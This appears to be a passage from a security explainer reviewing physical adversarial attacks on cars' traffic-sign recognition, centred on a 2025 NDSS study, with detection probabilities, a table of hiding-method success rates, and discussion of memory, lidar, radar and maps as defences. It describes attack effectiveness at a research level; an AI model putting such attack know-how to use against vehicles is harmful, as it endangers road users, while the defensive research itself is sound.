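*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025), a larger test, suggests that such successes are uncommon. It covered four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 bestselling brands in the United States.

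The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the patterns against openly available detectors. They tested 30 combinations of method, detector, sign and car. In 28, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two combinations hid the sign in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the patterns were tested on models they had not been optimised against.

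Some of the test conditions favoured the cars. They approached at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 metres away, which takes about 22 seconds. At 50 km/h, the same approach takes less than four seconds, so the system has far fewer chances to recognise the sign. The tests also used only printed patterns in bright afternoon sun (25,000 to 30,000 lux), so they provide no evidence about projections at dusk.

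### What memory adds

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its location, even when it was no longer visible. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. These three cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object in memory for no more than three seconds.

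With this kind of memory, one successful detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack. Suppose the approach gives the car $m$ separate chances to recognise the sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability $x$. The chance of hiding the sign throughout, and the chance of making a nonexistent sign register at least once, are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

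If an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five detection attempts, it has about a 3% chance of hiding a real sign all five times and a 97% chance of making a false sign register at least once. A defence that stores detected signs therefore makes hiding harder and false signs easier. Limited usable area doesn't protect against false signs either.

The researchers used a more detailed version of the hiding formula to reassess the three methods, which come from Eykholt and colleagues, *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 paper by Jia and colleagues. They printed the patterns, measured success at distances up to 30 metres, and this time let the attacker optimise against the same detector used in the test.

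| Hiding method | Average success per frame | Success in the worst 5 m stretch | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

A high average success rate can hide a stretch of road where the attack almost always fails. The pattern from Eykholt and colleagues worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would still recognise the sign. The estimates may be too low because the formula treats each chance as independent, when a pattern that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next.

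However, memory doesn't fully explain the results on the real cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that two attacks fooled had memory. A simpler explanation for why many of the attacks failed is that patterns optimised for one model often don't work on another. If so, the protection could weaken when an attacker has a better copy of the car's model.

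Memory could also help with objects other than signs. In the test with an A4 patch on a pedestrian, the detector's longest continuous miss was 2.30 seconds. A tracker that keeps objects in memory for three seconds might cover that gap if it had already detected the pedestrian, though it would have to estimate where a moving person had gone.

### What other sensors add

Fooling the camera may not be enough if the car has other sources of information. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves. A printed pattern can change a pedestrian's colours but not their position, so these sensors could still detect an obstacle. A map could show a stop sign that the camera missed. The attacker would then have to affect these other sources too, or make the car give the camera priority over them, however much of the object the pattern covers.

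Researchers have also attacked lidar and radar, so extra sensors don't guarantee protection. Defenders also can't assume that sign recognition uses these sensors. The NDSS study found 13 major brands that offer camera-based sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system combines the camera with other sources. Maps can't explain the failed attacks in its tests, because the researchers put up temporary signs on the roof of a car park.

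### Why not just cover the sign?

Attackers may have no reason to use an adversarial pattern. Hartnett and colleagues, whose own patches failed in overhead field tests, point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. They argue that an adversarial attack is a realistic threat only if the attacker has no easier or more effective option.

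Covering or removing a road sign would fool some people as well as the car, but a driver might notice that the sign is missing, and the road authority can replace it. An adversarial pattern can leave the sign readable to people, who may then have less reason to report it.

This reply works better for small patterns than for large ones. Lovisotto and colleagues say that putting a permanent patch on a sign is equivalent to removing or covering the sign, because the patch affects every passing car and passengers would become suspicious when their cars didn't stop. An attack that needs a large share of the sign to work reliably also loses much of its advantage over covering the sign with a plastic sheet. Area limits can therefore help defenders by making an attack easier to notice, even when they don't prevent it.

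An attacker can switch off a projection after one car has passed, leaving nothing for an inspector to find. A defender who relies on people noticing tampered signs therefore assumes that the tampering lasts long enough for someone to see it.
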